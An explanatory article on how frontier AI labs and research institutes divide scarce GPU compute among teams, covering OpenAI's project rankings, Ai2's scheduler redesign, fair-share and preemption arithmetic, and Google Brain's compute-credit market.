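# How frontier AI labs divide GPUs among their research teams

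## What is being divided, and why there is not enough

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Their researchers test ideas by training and running models on GPUs, and they ask for more GPU time than the labs have. Each lab therefore has to decide whose experiments run first.

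A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for video games. They suit neural networks well because a neural network's calculations are also mostly multiplications and additions. Google uses a chip it designed, the TPU, for the same work.

Teams compete for GPU hours, each of which is the use of one chip for one hour. Nvidia's H100, a common GPU in AI research, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and training runs usually get well under half of that. Suppose a run needs 10^25 operations, the low end of what Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI, estimated for OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. At 30% of peak speed, the run would take about 9.4 million GPU hours. It would occupy 10,000 GPUs for 39 days, during which no other team could use them, and would cost about $19 million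 at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

### Research, experiments and serving

AI labs use computing power, or "compute", in two main ways. Serving compute, also called inference compute, is used to answer customers' requests. When somebody asks ChatGPT a question, for example, GPUs in a data centre run the model to produce the reply. Research compute is used to develop models, which includes training the models that a lab releases and running the trials that come before.

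In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. A flagship run is the large training run that produces a lab's next main model. Experiment compute is the part of research compute used for trials and tests rather than for the final training of a released model.

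Final training runs probably made up a minority of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute that year and $1.8 billion on serving. About $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts that share at 9.6%.

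The estimate is uncertain. The total comes from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw, and its last quarter was still a projection. OpenAI didn't explain how it separated "training" from "research" spending, so Epoch AI added the two together. It then estimated the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The low values give a cost of about $130 million and the high values about $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of $5 billion.

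Besides experiments, the other nine-tenths also includes the cost of generating synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to train on) and of training models that are never released. Denain and Wu measure shares of spending rather than of calculations. Experiments waste more GPU time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the calculations than of the money.

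Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed more recent figures for their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu put the share of final runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Three companies is a small sample, though they differ widely in size and business. At OpenAI, the share may have fallen since 2024. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 did, while OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Denain and Wu's explanation is that a company at the frontier faces many plausible research directions and has to spend compute to find out which ones work at scale. If they are right, research teams compete mostly for the chance to run experiments.

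### Who decides

Labs divide compute at three levels. Executives split the company's GPUs between products and research. Research leaders split the research share among teams. Scheduling software then queues the teams' jobs and starts each one when enough GPUs are free.

Google and Meta divide their chips across the whole company before their AI labs divide them among research teams. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, whereas Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that own huge numbers of chips. Those companies also run other AI products and provide some of the capacity to outside cloud customers, so each lab has to compete with the rest of its company for GPUs.

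How a company's leaders split compute between research and serving can matter more to a research team than anything its own managers do. In the 2024 figures above, research accounted for nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, research and serving each had roughly half of the company's compute. A shift like that leaves every research team with a smaller share of the company's compute, however good its work is.

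Further down, GPUs can change hands within days. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how AI agents (models that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) have changed its research, describes one case. On August 7, 2026, after early signs that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their training and experiments to models without the new restrictions, and staff informally said the same. This was one week at one company, but it suggests that other work was ready to use most of the freed GPUs.

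### Why more GPUs have not ended the shortage

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. With one million H100s, a lab could do dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023.

Yet Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had been short of compute "for many years". In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, which the newsletter Key Context conducted at the launch of GPT-5.5 in 2026, he said that every team has people whose output is limited by their share of GPUs, and that decisions about who gets what lead to the company's "most intense internal conversations". Brockman has an interest in saying so, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, much of it for data centres, and a shortage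 is the best argument for building them. But the August episode fits his account, and there are good reasons why demand would keep up with supply.

Useful experiments need more compute as models get larger. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, while some inventions save more compute the larger the training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A researcher who tests only on small models can therefore throw away a good idea or promote a bad one. Suppose a convincing test takes 1% of the compute of a flagship run. If the next flagship run uses ten times as much compute, the test does too, and a lab with ten times the GPUs can run only as many tests as before. Mistakes in the larger flagship run also waste more compute, which is a reason to test more beforehand.

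Customers take a growing share of the new capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the world's capacity to produce tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, with the demand for them. Supply is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, according to the summary in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI calls the analysis informal and the two rates hard to compare directly, but the gap between them is large. Cheaper computing does not close the gap, because people respond by using so much more that total spending rises, a case of the Jevons paradox described in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Use also has plenty of room to grow. Brockman estimated in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* that perhaps 10 or 20 million people use AI agents, compared with about a billion who use ChatGPT.

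Each new researcher also brings ideas to test, and since 2026 each has had AI agents that write code and launch and monitor experiments. Until June of that year, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours than the people did. By mid-August they did 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. This spending has recently doubled about every month, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Agents need GPUs both to run their underlying model and to run the experiments they start.

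In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. It is hard to know how much of this is due to agents. OpenAI points out that its available compute also grew a lot in the same period, and people with more GPUs would run more experiments anyway. The company also has a commercial reason to present its agents as productive. But it expects compute to limit research more as agents remove other limits, and the reasoning is sound. If writing the code for an experiment takes an hour instead of a week, the wait for GPUs is a larger share of the total time.

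Even a lab with plenty of money cannot quickly buy more GPUs when it runs short. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the prospectus for the company's share offering that Anthropic has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure. But $125 billion to $150 billion of that is for capacity that only starts between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic also warned investors that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are competitors who could "prioritize their own compute needs". Companies list possible risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the warning does not show that a supplier has done this. The market is clearly tight, though. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of all AI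 chips sold grows about 2.5-fold. The labs can keep up that pace only by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

### Five views on who should come first

A lab without enough GPUs for every good use needs some idea of which uses to favour. Some people think leaders should pick a few large bets and give them most of the GPUs. Defenders of exploratory research want to reserve some compute for work whose value nobody can show in advance. Others would serve paying customers first, since their money pays for the next round of GPUs. Many safety researchers want a guaranteed share for safety work, because they expect it to lose out if it has to compete with products. Some people would keep the research staff small so that each researcher has many GPUs.

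Outsiders have little hard evidence on how labs choose among these. Companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute, as Denain and Wu remark. The figures above describe whole companies or, for Astra, classes of model, and none gives a single team's share. What outsiders know about teams comes mostly from interviews, leaks to reporters, and researchers who left a lab and named compute as one of their reasons. These sources have predictable biases. Executives who talk about scarcity are often raising money at the time. A researcher who has just resigned knows one team's side of the dispute, and readers cannot tell what an anonymous source stood to gain. The few published numbers tend to appear when a company sells shares and has to disclose part of its accounts, or when it chooses to release them, as OpenAI did in its September account of agents.

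## How a team gets its GPUs

OpenAI's executives have said more about how they divide GPUs than executives at any other frontier lab, though only in interviews. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, has given the fullest recent account of how scheduling software handles teams' jobs once the GPUs are divided.

### From proposal to budget at OpenAI

On a podcast in 2025, Greg Brockman described how OpenAI divided its GPUs. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who then ran products and business, set the split between research and the "applied" teams that build products. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the head of research, divided the research part. A small operations group then found the actual GPUs. When a new project needed some, the group took them from projects that were winding down.

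A researcher with a new idea therefore had to get it past Pachocki and Chen. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen said that every one to two months the two of them go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. The research staff numbered about 500, fewer than two per project. Spending ten minutes on each project would take 50 hours, so they probably rely on summaries from team leads for most of the list and argue mainly about the projects near the cut-off. Chen said the hardest decisions are those where he has to tell a team that OpenAI can't fund its project for now.

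Chen wants staff to learn the company's priorities from how it allocates GPUs. But the ranking doesn't fully determine who gets them, because researchers are "very creative" in making "backroom deals" for the GPUs they need. Chen didn't say what the deals involve, but if a team lent spare GPUs to a friend's project, for example, work that the leaders ranked low could still go ahead.

Chen also said that exploration gets more compute than training the models OpenAI releases, which agrees with Denain and Wu's estimate for 2024. The American Bazaar, relaying an early 2026 Financial Times story about OpenAI's turn towards ChatGPT, later reported him as saying that foundational research still accounts for most of the company's compute. But Epoch AI estimates that all research, foundational or not, accounted for only about half in 2025. Chen may count differently, or the split may have changed.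 He also competes with Meta for researchers, which gives him a reason to say that research comes first.

An older account describes a more formal budget. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more intelligent than humans. They said OpenAI gave each team a compute budget and reassessed it every quarter. A team that needed more before the next budget meeting could request "flex" compute, which was meant for new projects. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the Superalignment team whether its requests were approved, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped decide. The sources said OpenAI usually refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

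Flex compute is useful because research results don't arrive on a quarterly schedule. Suppose a small experiment succeeds in the third week of a 13-week quarter and the next step needs ten times as many GPUs. Without flex compute, the team must take GPUs from its other work or wait ten weeks. A ranking every one to two months shortens that wait. OpenAI hasn't said whether Chen's ranking replaced the quarterly budgets or helps to set them.

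### Who decides after the changes of 2026

Several of the people in these accounts no longer make decisions at OpenAI. McGrew and Murati left in September 2024, and Simo gave up her full-time role in July 2026 after a medical leave. eWeek's *Fidji Simo Leaves Full-Time OpenAI Role*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that her duties went to Brockman, chief financial officer Sarah Friar and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon. Altman had hired Simo so he could focus on research and infrastructure.

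Brockman is the most likely person to have taken over Simo's part in dividing GPUs between research and products. The Next Web reported that he remained responsible for AI infrastructure, including the Stargate data centres, during her leave. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, an unnamed source said he was meeting more customers and more teams across the company than ever before. He is now involved in both the supply of GPUs and the products that use them. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have said who decides the split, and Friar, who watches the company's spending, could have a lot of influence over it.

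The research side has changed less. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) still described Pachocki as the company's head of research in September. It isn't clear whether he and Chen still rank projects as they did in 2025.

Senior leaders can also end a team's work. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman said that OpenAI is "so compute bottlenecked" that it has to prune. He gave the example of Sora, the company's video generator, which he called amazing technology but not something OpenAI could prioritise. A team in that position loses its GPUs because its product no longer fits the company's plans, even if its research is good.

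### Why a budget is not enough

A budget entitles a team to GPU time, but each job still needs specific chips at a specific time. A researcher submits the job to the scheduler, the software that finds those chips. A training run on 512 GPUs generally needs all 512 at once, because the chips exchange results throughout the run and a missing one would hold up the rest.

Large jobs are hard to start because they need many GPUs to be free at the same time. NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* gives the example of two teams with equal priority, one submitting a steady stream of small jobs and the other a single large job. Whenever a few GPUs come free, a small job starts on them and the large job keeps waiting. The first team can end up with nearly the whole cluster.

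The scheduler could keep freed GPUs idle until there are enough for the large job, but this is expensive. If 50 GPUs come free each hour, collecting 500 takes ten hours, and on average 250 sit idle during that time. That wastes 2,500 GPU hours, or $5,000 at $2 per GPU hour. Many schedulers reduce the waste by "backfilling", or running short jobs on the waiting GPUs if they will finish before the large job can start. Backfilling works less well on a cluster full of training runs. ADMIN Magazine's *Mixed Workload Scheduling* points out that when a few jobs hold a large share of the GPUs for weeks, short jobs have fewer gaps to fill.

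Someone also has to tell the scheduler which waiting jobs matter most. Ai2 let its researchers decide this, and it worked so badly that Ai2 replaced the whole system.

### How priorities failed at Ai2

Ai2 trains openly published models and is much smaller than a frontier lab. About 150 researchers share its thousands of NVIDIA GPUs, which are in clusters of 88 to 1,024, according to its infrastructure team's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 9, 2026). OpenAI, by comparison, trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in a single run, Brockman told Stratechery. But Ai2 has the same basic problem of too few GPUs. At any moment, its researchers are asking for two to three times as many as it has.

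That ratio comes from the jobs people submit, and it may overstate what they need. Ai2 found some behaviour on its clusters that would inflate any such count.

Under the old system, researchers gave each job a priority and could protect it from preemption, the stopping of a running job so that another can use its GPUs. Each team had a limit on how many GPUs its protected jobs could hold at once. Beyond that limit, the team could use idle GPUs, but only for unprotected jobs.

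Eventually every running job had HIGH priority. Researchers gave up nothing by claiming it, and anyone who honestly marked a job as less urgent would wait behind everyone who did not. The scheduler could no longer use the label to choose among HIGH-priority jobs, and jobs with lower priorities got no GPU time.

Some researchers also started jobs that did nothing, just to hold on to GPUs. They did this because the owner of a large run needs a few GPUs immediately to find the fault when it breaks, and new debugging jobs took too long to start. These idle jobs took GPUs away from everyone else. Ai2 distinguishes "occupancy", the share of available GPU time assigned to jobs, from "utilization", the share of a GPU's capacity that a job actually uses. Idle jobs made the cluster look busier than it was because they raised occupancy without doing any work.

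Protection from preemption also caused trouble for the engineers. Before repairing a machine that was running a protected job, they had to agree on a time with the job's owner. These negotiations came to take up most of the time that on-call engineers spent answering support requests.

Ai2 first tried stricter controls on who could set which priority. It then bypassed the scheduler and gave important projects exclusive use of certain GPUs. Teams on those projects had no reason to exaggerate their priority or hold GPUs with idle jobs, but they didn't always have an experiment ready, so their GPUs sometimes sat unused while other teams waited.

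### Budgets of GPU time

Under Ai2's new system, teams own a share of GPU time instead of particular GPUs. Leaders set each research effort's share in advance, based on the impact they expect from it. Managers then divide their share among the projects and researchers under them. The scheduler uses these shares to order jobs as they arrive.

Suppose Ai2's leaders gave language models 50% of a 1,000-GPU cluster, the manager of that area gave 40% of that share to one project, and the project's lead gave 25% of the project's share to one researcher. The researcher would have 5% of the cluster, or 33,600 GPU hours over four weeks. She could use 50 GPUs continuously or 350 GPUs for four days. In a hierarchical system like this, time she doesn't use typically goes first to her own project, then to other projects under the same manager, and finally to the rest of the institute.

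Giving an experiment priority now uses up some of the researcher's hours, so a doubtful experiment on Monday leaves her fewer for a better one on Thursday. She knows more about her own experiments than any executive does, and the budget gives her a reason to use that knowledge. The leaders only have to compare whole research efforts. Ai2 argues that this is the easier judgement, because people can debate in advance which efforts matter most, but nobody can forecast when a new experiment will need GPUs.

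Researchers who used to compete by inflating their jobs' priorities can still oversell their projects to managers. But they now argue in the open, before the jobs exist, and once per budget rather than every time two jobs need the same GPUs.

The third part of Ai2's system, after the budgets and the shares, is what it calls a time-slicing contract. Time-slicing generally means that jobs take turns on the same GPUs. After a job has run for a certain time, the scheduler may pause it to run another and resume it later. This keeps the GPUs in use when there are more jobs than GPUs, without making anyone wait for a month-long run to end. It also removes the main reason for holding GPUs with idle jobs, as long as short debugging jobs get their turn quickly.

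Apostolos Kokolis and colleagues described the limits on jobs in two of Meta's research clusters, which had about 24,000 GPUs between them, in a 2024 paper on the clusters' reliability. To make room for a more important job, the scheduler could stop only a job that had run for at least two hours. No job could run for more than seven days. The two-hour minimum gives each job time to make some progress, and the seven-day limit prevents anyone from holding GPUs indefinitely. A run that needs longer has to save its state and go back into the queue.

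### What happens when a team comes back

Fair-share scheduling brings each team's use over time towards its assigned share while letting other teams use whatever it leaves idle. Suppose team A is assigned 60% of 1,000 GPUs and team B 40%. Team A spends a week planning and runs nothing, so team B, which has plenty of work, uses all 1,000 GPUs and gets 168,000 GPU hours instead of its usual 67,200. When team A returns with enough jobs to fill the cluster, how many GPUs each team gets depends on the details of the scheduling policy.

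If the scheduler ignores past usage, team A gets 600 GPUs and team B goes back to 400. Team A gets no compensation for the 100,800 GPU hours it did not use, even though team B benefited from them. This rule is easy to understand, but it encourages teams to keep all their GPUs busy, even when they have nothing worthwhile to run.

A scheduler that counts all past use would favour team A until the totals reached 60% and 40%. Even if team A got every GPU and team B got none, this would take ten and a half days, because team A would have only 400 GPUs more than its normal share. If team A were absent for two months, team B would then be shut out for about three months, which no lab would accept.

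Most systems therefore let old use fade. Slurm, a scheduler that many supercomputers run, halves the weight of past use every seven days unless an administrator changes the setting. In its classic method, a team's fair-share score is

2^(−U/S)

where S is the team's assigned share and U is its share of recent, weighted use. A team that has used exactly its share scores 0.5. If both teams had done so before team A's week off, team A's part of the weighted use falls from 60% to 30% during that week, and team B's rises from 40% to 70%. Team A then scores 0.71 and team B 0.30, so team A's jobs go ahead in the queue. If team A gets every GPU, the scores are equal again after a little under six days. By then it has recovered about 54% of the hours it missed.

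The half-life is therefore a policy decision, although it looks like a technical setting. A long half-life lets a team save up GPU time for a big run, but leaves other teams short of GPUs for long periods. A short one makes teams use their time roughly as it becomes available, which suits people who run many small experiments.

### Stopping a running job

Even with a high score, team A has to wait for team B's jobs to finish if the scheduler can't stop them. If each job runs for ten days and they end at evenly spaced times, 100 GPUs come free each day, and team A needs six days to get even its basic 600.

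With preemption, a team can have its GPUs within the hour. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how this works at Runway, a company that trains video-generation models. Important teams have reserved GPUs, and any they leave idle go into a shared pool. In the paper's example, one team uses 64 of its 80 GPUs, another uses 24 of its 40, and a third uses none of its 32. The 64 idle GPUs are available through the pool, but only for jobs that can be interrupted. When a team wants its GPUs back, the system stops the pool's lowest-priority jobs first and, where priorities are equal, those that have run for the shortest time.

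The handover can take 20 to 30 minutes, since jobs need time to shut down and stopping one can force others to stop. The stopped jobs also lose any work done since their last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. In the example above, with team B's jobs saving once an hour, team A's return would waste about 300 GPU hours on repeated work across 600 GPUs, plus about 250 during a 25-minute handover. At $2 per GPU hour, that is $1,100, compared with about $200,000 for leaving 600 GPUs idle for a week.

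Reclaiming GPUs is more disruptive if teams do it several times a day, or if one job spans the whole cluster. If team B were using all 1,000 GPUs for a single training run, taking back 600 would stop the entire run. It might not restart on the remaining 400, because the model and the data it is processing may not fit in their memory. A flagship run is an even worse candidate for preemption, because much of the lab's plan for the year depends on it.

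Runway's engineers report that lending idle GPUs raised utilisation by more than 20 percentage points, though they don't give the level before or after. They also found that the software wasn't enough on its own, because researchers had to write jobs that save often and restart cleanly, and accept that a job on borrowed GPUs might stop at any time.

An organisation can reserve more GPUs for its teams than it owns, on the assumption that they won't all use their full shares at once. According to NVIDIA's scheduler documentation, there may then be no free machine for some jobs, even if their team is within its quota. Kafonek and Dorsey describe an automatic check that blocks any change that would promise more GPUs than Runway has. They also note that reducing a team's quota doesn't stop the jobs it already has running. A cut may therefore have no effect until another team needs the GPUs or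 the current jobs end.

### Why teams ask for more than they need

Researchers have a reason to ask for more GPUs than they need, because with too few they could miss a deadline, while asking for too many usually does them little harm. Managers can't easily check these requests, since the person asking knows the work best, so they expect exaggeration and cut what people ask for. Researchers who know this ask for even more, and anyone who asks only for what they need risks getting too little.

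Measuring how much teams use their GPUs, instead of asking them, does not solve the problem. Ai2 retells an anecdote from Ali Ghodsi and colleagues' 2011 paper introducing Dominant Resource Fairness, a method of dividing a cluster. A search company gave people dedicated machines only if they could guarantee to keep them busy, so users added infinite loops to their code to keep measured utilisation high. An AI lab that took GPUs away from teams with low utilisation would give teams a reason to do the same with pointless training runs, which are harder to spot than infinite loops.

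Ghodsi and colleagues wanted a rule that gives users nothing to gain by lying about what their jobs need. Their method identifies the resource of which each user takes the largest fraction and makes those fractions equal. In their example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. A gets three tasks and B gets two, which gives A two-thirds of the memory and B two-thirds of the processors. If A claimed that each task needed 6 gigabytes, each would count as a larger share of the memory, and A would get enough resources for only 2.25 tasks.

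The method prevents one kind of lie, but it doesn't show whether Ann's tasks are worth running, which is what a research leader most needs to know. A fixed budget helps, because people who can't get more hours by exaggerating have to choose among their own jobs. But they have a reason to exaggerate again when managers set the next budget, especially if managers take unused hours as a sign that a team needed fewer.

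Google Brain, which became part of Google DeepMind in 2023, tried allocating GPU time through an internal market in compute credits. In 2025, OpenAI relied instead on the judgement of Pachocki and Chen, who looked at every project. They can notice exaggeration that a formula would not detect. But they can also misjudge a field they know less well, and they may favour a researcher who argues well over one with a better experiment.

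### What other labs have disclosed

Anthropic and SpaceXAI do not appear to have publicly described how their research teams get GPUs. Google DeepMind does not seem to have described its current procedure either, although reporters have covered how Google's cloud business and its researchers compete for the same chips. In its 2024 paper, Meta explains the rules of a scheduler but not how managers decided what each project deserved. The paper also predates Meta Superintelligence Labs, which was formed in 2025 and may work quite differently.

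The Chinese lab DeepSeek has described an unusually loose system. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that anyone with an idea could use the company's training cluster at any time without approval. Once an idea showed promise, DeepSeek would allocate resources to it from the top down. The cluster's design made this more practical. DeepSeek's paper *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a time-sharing scheduler that requires every job to save its progress and stop when it receives a signal, so an unapproved experiment need not block a more important run for long. Liang was speaking as a founder who wanted to attract researchers, and DeepSeek was then a small company. Still, his account separates the decision to let someone try an idea from the decision to back it with a large part of the lab's GPUs, while OpenAI's ranking combines the two.

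## The case for a few large bets

People who favour a few large bets argue that some results appear only in large training runs, so a lab that splits its GPUs evenly may never see them. They think leaders should choose a few ideas, move GPUs to those that start to work, and stop work on the rest.

David Luan argues for a few large bets based on his experience at two labs. He led engineering at OpenAI while it developed its early language models, including GPT-3, and then co-led Google Brain. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 podcast interview, he compared a research leader to a "portfolio allocator" whose job is to gather very good people around a few ideas and see those ideas through. He would "leave some room" for researchers' own projects, but he thinks a leader who promotes a great many ideas will never get enough people and chips for any of them.

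A lab has to combine improvements and train at a larger scale to find out whether they work together. Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher and one of the inventors of the Transformer, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025 that improvements that look good separately fail to work together about half the time.

### How Google Brain shared its chips

Google Brain was a research group in which people mostly chose their own projects. Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), an essay by a former member, credits this freedom with producing the Transformer, the TPU and other breakthroughs. The writer's own team worked on machine learning for smell.

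Brain similarly gave each researcher compute credits, which bought chips at a price that rose and fell with demand, according to former Google researchers Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie in Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026). Shazeer called the system a "UBI", or universal basic income, in which everyone had one credit and people could pool their credits.

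The exact rules don't seem to be public, but a simple example shows how such a market works. Suppose 100 researchers have one credit each and share 5,000 chips. A credit buys 50 chips when everyone wants to run something, and 100 when half of them are away. In a busy week, a job on 1,000 chips costs 20 credits, so the researcher who wants to run it needs the credits of 19 colleagues.

Luan remembers the real numbers as about the same. He said anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to convince 19 or 20 colleagues "not to do work". He thinks Google should have given half of its TPUs to Shazeer, who was already talking about models with a trillion parameters. He believes Google would then have beaten OpenAI easily.

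Goldie remembers pooling more fondly. Researchers used their teammates' credits while the teammates slept or were on holiday, and she told Bloomberg it was "a powerful way that you could bond together". But credits borrowed overnight aren't enough to run a giant job. A researcher who used four teammates' credits for ten hours every night, and her own around the clock, would average about 2.7 credits.

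### Why equal shares can produce nothing

Suppose a project is worth nothing unless it gets at least T chips. If a lab divides C chips equally among N projects and C/N is less than T, every project fails. In the example above, with a threshold of 1,000 chips, 100 equal shares of 50 produce no results. Concentrating the same chips would fund five projects. If each had a 10% chance of success, the lab would have a 41% chance of at least one success.

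Spreading chips across many small projects is better if small projects also produce something and each extra chip adds less than the one before. If a project's value grows with the square root of its chips, for example, 100 projects with 50 chips each are worth about 4.5 times as much as five projects with 1,000 each. The case for large bets therefore depends on how many of a lab's most valuable projects need a minimum number of chips to produce anything.

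In practice, GPT-3 had to be trained on many chips at once, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date by the time it is finished. Training it took about 3 × 10^23 operations. That would take about 14 weeks on 1,000 of the TPUs that Google had in 2020, running at 30% of their peak speed. On one researcher's 50 chips, it would take more than five years.

Relying on colleagues to volunteer their chips makes such a run unlikely. If 19 particular colleagues must all agree, and each does so independently with probability 0.8, the chance that all of them agree is

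0.8^19 ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4%. Even at 0.95 each, it is only 38%.

This overstates the difficulty if Brain's researchers could ask someone else after a refusal. If they could ask 30 colleagues and needed any 19 to agree, the chance of success would rise to about 99%. But 0.8 is a generous guess for the probability that someone would agree to stop their own experiments for 14 weeks. If that probability is 0.5, the chance of finding 19 is about 10%.

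Colleagues had good reasons to refuse to lend their chips. The former Brain researcher writes that Google for some time tied promotions to outside recognition of researchers' work, so someone who lent chips to another person's run might publish fewer papers and perhaps miss a promotion. Even those who wanted the large run to happen would have been better off if others gave up chips instead.

### Did the credits cost Google GPT-3?

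Luan's explanation reflects well on him, since he helped lead the team that won. He was running a start-up, Adept, at the time, and predicted in the same interview that a new generation of companies would beat the established labs as OpenAI had beaten Google. He later defended his move from Adept to Amazon in similar terms, saying it was "perfectly rational" for companies to gather a critical mass of talent and compute, according to *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire*.

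Luan also was not at Google during the period he is explaining. *Amazon bets on AI agents to win the race* (2025), a summary of another interview, says he was at OpenAI until mid-2020, and OpenAI had published GPT-3 that May. He saw Brain's credit market for chips only after he joined Google, and inferred that it was what had held Brain back earlier.

Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, told Latent Space in February 2026 that he would "somewhat agree" with his account. But when Dean explained what had gone wrong, he talked more about separate teams than about credits. Part of Brain was building large language models, other parts of Brain and Google Research were building models that also handled images, and DeepMind had its own versions of both. Ending Brain's credits would not have brought DeepMind's chips or researchers into the same project.

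Brain's leaders could also override the usual limits, at least in the early years. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an edited transcript of a 2026 Google video, Oriol Vinyals recalled that when he told Dean a project had run out of processors, Dean would change a number on an internal site and double its capacity. Dean confirmed that he had "superuser powers" then, but said growing demand eventually caught up with them.

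Google completed a larger training run than GPT-3's before it merged its labs. PaLM, announced in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many. It isn't clear whether colleagues gave the team their credits or leaders gave it the chips directly. Brain's culture may have delayed large runs, but it didn't prevent them.

Google also had its own reasons to be cautious about language models. Dean told the Dwarkesh Podcast that its staff were using an internal chatbot before ChatGPT came out. Google didn't release it because the models made too many factual errors for a search company and sometimes said offensive things, and Google didn't realise how useful they would be for tasks other than search. These reasons better explain why Google released a chatbot late than why OpenAI trained GPT-3 first. Still, a company that doubts a technology's usefulness is less likely to give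 it half its chips, whatever its system for allocating them.

OpenAI needed a large bet more than Google did. A small lab copying Google Brain's range of projects would have had fewer people and chips for each project. Luan said part of his job at OpenAI was to explain why the lab was more than a smaller Google Brain.

Luan's explanation is therefore plausible as one of several. Equal credits probably made it slower and harder for Shazeer to start a giant run. These accounts don't show whether Google would have beaten OpenAI without equal credits.

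### A market that allows large bids

A market for chips can accommodate large jobs. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Google, much older than the paper's date, in which engineering teams bid for processors, memory and disk space. Each team listed the bundles it would accept and the most it would pay. The auction started with low prices and raised the price of any resource in short supply until demand no longer exceeded supply. Each team received either one of its bundles in full or nothing, so it never paid for only some of the machines it needed.

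An auction like this would let a Brain researcher bid for 1,000 chips at once, but she would still lose with only one credit a week. Borrowing wouldn't help her much, because a 14-week run at 20 credits a week would take 280 credits, more than five years of her income. She could win if leaders gave her 20 credits a week, which is close to what Luan wanted Google to do for Shazeer. The main obstacle was that everyone started with the same number of credits, which a lab could change while keeping the market.

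### The merger of Brain and DeepMind

Google chose to put its leaders in charge instead. Dean wrote in a one-page memo that the company was "being stupid" by splitting up its compute and best people, and proposed a single effort to train one model. That effort became Gemini, which began in early 2023. That April, Google merged Brain with its London lab DeepMind, which Bloomberg describes as the more top-down of the two.

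The merger changed what researchers had to do to get chips. At Brain, a person with an unpopular idea still had a credit to use on it. Google DeepMind still has a pool for individual researchers, but Dai said it shrinks when the company is training large models. Researchers who want more chips tend to choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next Gemini, because leaders find these easier to justify. Dai said one large run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work as a result.

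Dai said this after leaving to found a start-up, and he named better control over chips as one advantage of doing so. Google told Bloomberg it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" that balances the needs of customers and users with long-term research. In the statement Bloomberg printed, Google didn't deny the pause.

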